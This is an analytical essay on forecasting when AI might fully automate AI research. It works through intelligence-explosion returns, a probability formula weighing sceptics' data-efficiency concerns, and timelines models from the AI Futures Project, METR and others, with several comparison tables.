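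They explain the idea with a simple example. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need 4.5 months, so progress slows down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish it in 1.5 months, and if the third takes 4.5 papers, four AIs finish it in just over one month. The doublings then speed up so much that the model predicts infinite progress after eight months. Physical limits would prevent that, but nobody knows how far away they are.

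In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and twice as many AIs are available to do it. The time needed therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1 this equals 1, and the doublings come at a steady pace. They speed up when r is above 1 and slow down when it is below 1.

Eth and Davidson estimated r from past research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research effort grew. For image recognition, the central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. They raised their estimate to between 1 and 4 to account for improvements that such measurements miss. Then they lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because an explosion would have to run on a fixed stock of chips, whereas past researchers had more computing power every year.

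That last adjustment matters a great deal. Suppose that r was 1.2 in the past, but half of the gains depended on growing compute. On fixed chips, the same research would bring only half as many doublings, and r would be 0.6. If the first doubling takes a month in both cases, the formula gives:

| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 0.9 months | 1.6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 0.6 months | 6.3 months |
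| Tenth doubling | 11 days | 5.3 years |
| Total for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 6.3 months | 14 years |

With r at 0.6 there is no explosion, but the first four doublings still bring a 16-fold improvement in about nine months.

The main evidence for halving r is the transformer's growing advantage in larger training runs, but a correction in the other direction could cancel the halving. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI notes that some estimates of r assume software improves only threefold a year, while Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold. For the same growth in research effort, the tenfold rate would make r about 2.1 times as large. An r of 1.2 would become about 2.5, and halving it would leave about 1.26, just enough for an explosion.

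Other evidence is equally hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that a model in which thinking alone drives progress will overstate the case for an explosion if experiments matter too. The main estimate in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) was that extra thinking can replace extra computing power in research. But if researchers need experiments the size of the largest models, the same reasoning suggests that it can't. Such experiments have become much more expensive, and companies have spent a larger share of their budgets on compute, as they would if thinking could not replace it.

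The model also leaves out the time needed to train each new system. With r at 1.2, the tenth doubling would take 11 days, while pretraining a leading model has taken months. AIs might shorten this with smaller experiments and shorter training runs, but the formula does not show whether they could. One reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, another Forethought analysis, worried that the formal presentation makes such estimates look more certain than they are. This criticism is fair because plausible changes to the assumptions can move r above or below 1.

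Most of these estimates also measure computing power, while the sceptics are concerned about data. Eth and Davidson cite one exception. The amount of data needed to reach a given score in Atari games halved every ten to 18 months, and the estimate of r was 1.6. At that pace, a thousandfold reduction in data would take eight to 15 years, or about three to five years if research went three times as fast. Language models may not follow the same trend, but the Atari result shows that people can make steady progress on sample efficiency when they measure it.

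### Kokotajlo and Erdil on what follows automation

Kokotajlo told Patel that progress would probably accelerate a lot once companies had automated AI research, which is why he expects data inefficiency to fade quickly. His argument does not require r to stay above 1 for long. Even if the burst of progress ended within a year, AIs could discover a better learning algorithm in that time, especially if thousands of them were looking for one.

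Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, doubts that the burst would be so large. He points out that an explosion would require the feedback loop to continue through many orders of magnitude before fading, with a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed data apart from what AIs generate. The result would be something like ten years of progress in six months, which is 20 times the normal speed. Forethought estimates three times the normal speed at parity, so nearly all of the difference would have to come from the loop itself. Erdil is right that the evidence on r is too uncertain to justify much confidence in an explosion.

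But Kokotajlo's order of events assumes that premise 2 is false, so someone who accepts premise 2 can't use the later explosion to answer premise 4. They can count only the help that AIs give before they can do the whole job. The formula for r overstates that help because it assumes that no part of the research has to wait for people. Even so, a twofold or threefold speed-up would make a radical improvement considerably more likely within a few years, whether or not Erdil is right about the explosion.

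## How should a forecaster combine the two sides?

How much such a speed-up should change a forecast depends on whether the first superhuman AI researcher needs a radical improvement at all. A forecaster doesn't have to be certain about that. For a forecast that runs to the end of 2028, four probabilities are enough:

- q is the chance that a superhuman AI researcher requires a radical improvement in learning algorithms.
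- a is the chance that today's methods and refinements produce one in time, if no radical improvement is necessary.
- l is the chance that the improvement arrives in time, if it is necessary.
- b is the chance that the improvement, once it arrives, is enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

The forecast adds up the two ways of getting there:

(1 − q)a + qlb

The sceptics' first three premises are reasons for a high q, and premise 4 is a reason for a low l.

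### Two illustrative forecasts

The inputs below are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| | q | a | l | b | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 15% |
| Sceptic with the optimist's l | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 24% |
| Sceptic with the optimist's q | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
| Sceptic with the optimist's q and a | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 57% |
| Optimist | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 60% |

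Most of the gap comes from q, because the two people are 60 points apart on q and only 20 apart on l. Changing either input by ten percentage points has a similar effect on the sceptic's forecast. Raising l by ten adds 4.8 points, and lowering q by ten adds 4.4. To reach 41% by changing l alone, the sceptic would have to raise it to 65%.

The optimist's forecast barely depends on how soon a new learning algorithm will arrive. Doubling l to 0.6 raises the forecast by only four points, because the optimist doubts that the breakthrough is needed.

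Someone who finds both people equally credible can average their forecasts, which gives 37.5%. Averaging their inputs first gives 36.5%, so the choice makes little difference here.

### Starting values for q and l

Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast suggests a q of about 0.3, the chance they gave that a scientific problem would separate a superhuman coder from a superhuman researcher.

For l, a forecaster could start from the two radical improvements of the past 15 years. At that rate, the chance of another in the 25 months to the end of 2028 is 24%. If AI makes the search 1.7 times as fast, the chance rises to 38%. But Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that AI helps much less. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40%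 of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%. With a 10% speed-up, the chance is 26%.

All of these figures are probably too high for l, because neither of the past two leaps clearly helped models learn from less data.

Erdil estimated the chance differently in 2025, by treating evolution as a search for a good learning algorithm. Physical limits suggest this search used at most 10⁴⁵ operations, while AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total. Erdil assumed that the amount needed to match the brain's algorithms was equally likely to fall in any of the 15 to 19 orders of magnitude between those totals. He expected developers to cover about three of these by the end of the decade, which gives a chance of up to 20%, and he halved it to allow for errors in the model. At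 the same pace, developers would cover about 1.25 orders of magnitude in the 25 months to the end of 2028, and the chance would be 7 to 9% before halving.

That is close to the sceptic's 10%, but matching the brain is a harder goal than finding one radical improvement. The equal spread across orders of magnitude is also just a way of expressing ignorance, and people don't search as blindly as evolution did.

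### When the inputs depend on each other

The value of l should be the chance of a breakthrough in cases where a superhuman researcher needs one, which may differ from the overall chance. Suppose a forecaster has a q of 0.5, an a of 0.6 and a b of 0.7. She thinks the chance of a radical improvement by the end of 2028 is 50% if today's methods are enough, because automated researchers would help to find it. If today's methods aren't enough, she thinks the chance is 10%. Her overall chance is 30%, but l should be 10%. Using 30% would give a forecast of 40.5% instead of 33.5%.

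Both l and b depend on when the breakthrough happens. A company that finds a new algorithm in early 2027 has almost two years to train a large model with it, but one that finds it in November 2028 has almost no time. A forecaster who raises l only because late discoveries now seem more likely should therefore lower b.

Fast progress can also raise both l and b. Suppose AI help is equally likely to be strong, with l = 0.5 and b = 0.9, or weak, with l = 0.1 and b = 0.3. Multiplying the averages gives 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. The correct figure is 24%, the average of 45% (0.5 × 0.9) and 3% (0.1 × 0.3). The forecaster can avoid this error by multiplying l and b within each case before averaging.

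### What forecasters expect

Patel's change of mind is mostly a change in q. In his December 2025 essay, he called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would find an algorithm that people had sought for most of a century. Earlier in 2026, he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

By November, Patel expected AIs to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had spent three months debating the question, and the progress in mathematics impressed him most. He did not base his forecast on models having become efficient learners, and he no longer thinks AI research requires efficient learning.

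The AI Futures Project changed its forecast even faster. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. The biggest reason was METR's estimate that research at Anthropic had sped up. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Lifland's August median for an easier milestone, the automated coder, was January 2030 (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*).

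The group's forecasts had moved a lot before that. In December 2025, its new model put full coding automation three to five years later than its old one had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Because these dates moved so much within a year, a forecaster should give them wide margins of error.

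Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is also worried about the next year. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's forecast as a one in three chance of a superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's separate estimate that the risk of people losing control of AI over the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%.

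Since 2001, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, according to the AI Futures Project. He first made that forecast more than a decade before deep learning began to dominate AI, so recent results are not the reason for it.

A 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project also cites, produced much later dates. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task without help, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Machines that could do every task could also do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on the question's wording. The academics also answered before the first reasoning models came out.

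| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | Within a couple of years |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion producing AIs more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
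| Erdil | The same explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |
| Legg | Human-level AI | 50% by 2028 |
| AI academics surveyed in 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every possible task | Median 2047 |

Only the first two rows are about the milestone in the formula. Erdil's 20% is for an explosion as well as automated research, so his chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 could be much higher. Someone could expect automated AI research in 2028 and still say 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, if some of those tasks need data that takes decades to collect. Tadepalli similarly says that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research but not about what happens afterwards.

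Small differences in how the question is worded can also change the forecast. Lifland and colleagues now describe a superhuman AI researcher as the point where a company would rather have only its AIs than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. This test compares total output, so speed and numbers can make up for weak learning. A forecaster might set q at 0.3 for this test but at 0.6 for one that requires an AI to do every part of the best researcher's job. If a is 0.6, l is 0.2 and b is 0.6, the forecast would be 46% for the first test and 31% for the second.

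Several of the forecasts also assume that nobody slows down. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2028 on that assumption, but sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past then, their overall forecast is 45%.

### How timelines models treat missing algorithms

The best-known timelines model comes from the AI Futures Project. It tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. More effective compute makes AIs better at coding, and later at research taste. Better AIs then speed up the research that makes software more efficient. The group runs the model many times with different guesses for the inputs to get a range of dates.

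In the model, software becomes more efficient as research accumulates, although ideas get harder to find. The model has no separate step for discovering a new way of learning. Kokotajlo has wondered whether to give new paradigms a yearly chance of changing the trend instead. The model also assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. In December 2025, Lifland adjusted his forecast by hand to allow for possible data shortages and unknown mistakes, which moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032.

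A simpler calculation in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* makes the assumption easier to see. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The calculation assumes that u − 1 doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a u of 20. So u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The calculation assumes that whatever let AI help with the first half of the work will also let it do the rest.

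METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, has eight parameters instead of the 33 in the AI Futures Project's model at the time. The share of AI research that AIs can do, f, follows an S-shaped curve:

f = 1 / (1 + (E/effective compute)^v)

E is the effective compute at which AIs can do half of the work, and v sets how quickly that share rises as effective compute grows. In the middle of Kwa's range for v, effective compute must grow about 17-fold for the share to rise from 50% to 73%. Each further 17-fold increase raises the share again, to 88%, 95%, 98% and then 99.3%.

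Suppose instead that the last 5% of the work requires a kind of learning that more effective compute can't provide. The curve would flatten at 95%, and people would still have to do the rest. By Amdahl's law, AIs could then multiply the researchers' labour by 20 at most. But until AIs do most of the work, this curve looks much like one that doesn't flatten, so a forecaster can't tell from 2026 data which curve is right.

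Kwa thinks any reasonable timelines model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. He describes a wall as including "no architectural breakthroughs", along with slower growth in computing power and staff. His forecast therefore largely excludes the case that worries the sceptics. A forecaster who uses such a model should treat its result mainly as an estimate of a, and allow for q separately.

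That allowance shouldn't be too large. The trends that these models extend already include the gains from the transformer and RLVR, so extending them assumes that similar advances will continue. Multiplying the model's result by 1 − q and adding nothing for l would leave out breakthroughs that the trend already partly includes.

Fitting the model to new evidence doesn't add the missing step either. Even with its most aggressive inputs, the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's report implied such a speedup. They kept only the simulations that matched it and got a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. This method can show which of the model's futures best fit the evidence, but it can't identify a future the model omits. The METR note also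 found that one uncertain parameter, which controls whether AIs master ever longer tasks at an accelerating rate, could move the original model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

### Errors that sceptics and optimists make

Sceptics can easily count one weakness several times. Low sample efficiency, the lack of continual learning, poor generalisation and weak research taste sound like four separate obstacles. If each has a 50% chance of being solved by the end of 2028 and they are independent, the chance of solving all four is about 6%. But if they share a cause, one discovery could solve them all, and the chance rises to 50%. The right figure is probably in between, because better continual learning would improve research taste but would not provide the computing power to practise it on large training runs.

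A forecaster can make a similar mistake with the formula. The value of a applies only if no radical improvement is necessary, so a sceptic who has already raised q because models learn slowly shouldn't lower a for the same reason. If the sceptic in the example cut a from 0.7 to 0.5 that way, the forecast would wrongly fall from 19% to 15%.

Optimists can count the same evidence more than once too. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three methods of forecasting the automated coder gave almost the same date. But he had guessed the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledged that it might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed its views. In November, the group's extrapolations used Anthropic's benchmark scores, its staff's reports of their own productivity and its figures on automated work, so anything unusual at Anthropic could have affected all of them. Tadepalli suspects that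 one such influence was a large increase in the computing power Anthropic gave its researchers for experiments.

Forecasters run into trouble when they apply benchmarks to abilities the benchmarks don't test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from benchmarks with the length of real research tasks that AIs complete inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33 and task lengths doubled every four months, progress on real work would be delayed by about 20 months but not stopped. But Naam found that the gap widened between June and October, and the delay grows if the gap does.

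Extrapolation can also make forecasters too cautious. Erdil points to a 2016 table of what AI could do, which included none of the abilities that seemed most important by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions. He thinks trends are useful for predicting progress on tasks that AI already does tolerably well, but not on tasks it can't do at all. Learning on the job as people do is closer to the second kind, so today's low scores are little help in predicting when AI will be able to do it.

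When people say that nobody knows how to fix a problem, they often mean that nobody will fix it soon, which doesn't follow. In early 2022, nobody had shown that rewarding correct answers could turn a language model into a strong reasoner, and OpenAI showed it less than three years later. It is also a mistake to assume that every obstacle will be overcome because so many have been. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo describes the past ten years as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome", but catastrophic forgetting has been a problem for neural networks since their early days.

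### What should change q or l

| Observation | Effect on q | Effect on l |
|---|---|---|
| A model's results keep improving with time spent on a project about as fast as a person's do | Lower | Little |
| After training on thousands of past research projects, a model matches new published inventions by itself | Lower | Higher |
| Models master their practice tasks but, after much more training, still misjudge large training runs | Higher | Little |
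| AI makes research several times as fast while people still choose its direction | Slightly lower | Higher |
| A new method teaches skills from 100 times fewer examples, and the saving holds in larger models | Little | Higher |
| Well-funded alternatives to today's language models work only at small scale | Little | Lower |

Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that the first observation could change his forecast a lot in either direction. In the August update, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. These results should lower q a little, but the sceptics are mostly concerned about decisions that nobody can check easily.

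How far q should move depends on how surprising the observation would be if the sceptics were right. Suppose a forecaster thinks a speed-up like Anthropic's had a 50% chance if today's methods are enough, and a 25% chance if they aren't. A q of 80% should then fall to 67%. It shouldn't fall much further, because people at Anthropic can supply the learning that the models lack.

A forecaster should also update q as time passes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. If 2028 ends without one, the optimist in the example should raise q from 20% to 40%, and the sceptic from 80% to 88%. If companies deliberately slow down before then, both should raise q by less, because the slowdown would be another explanation for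 the delay.
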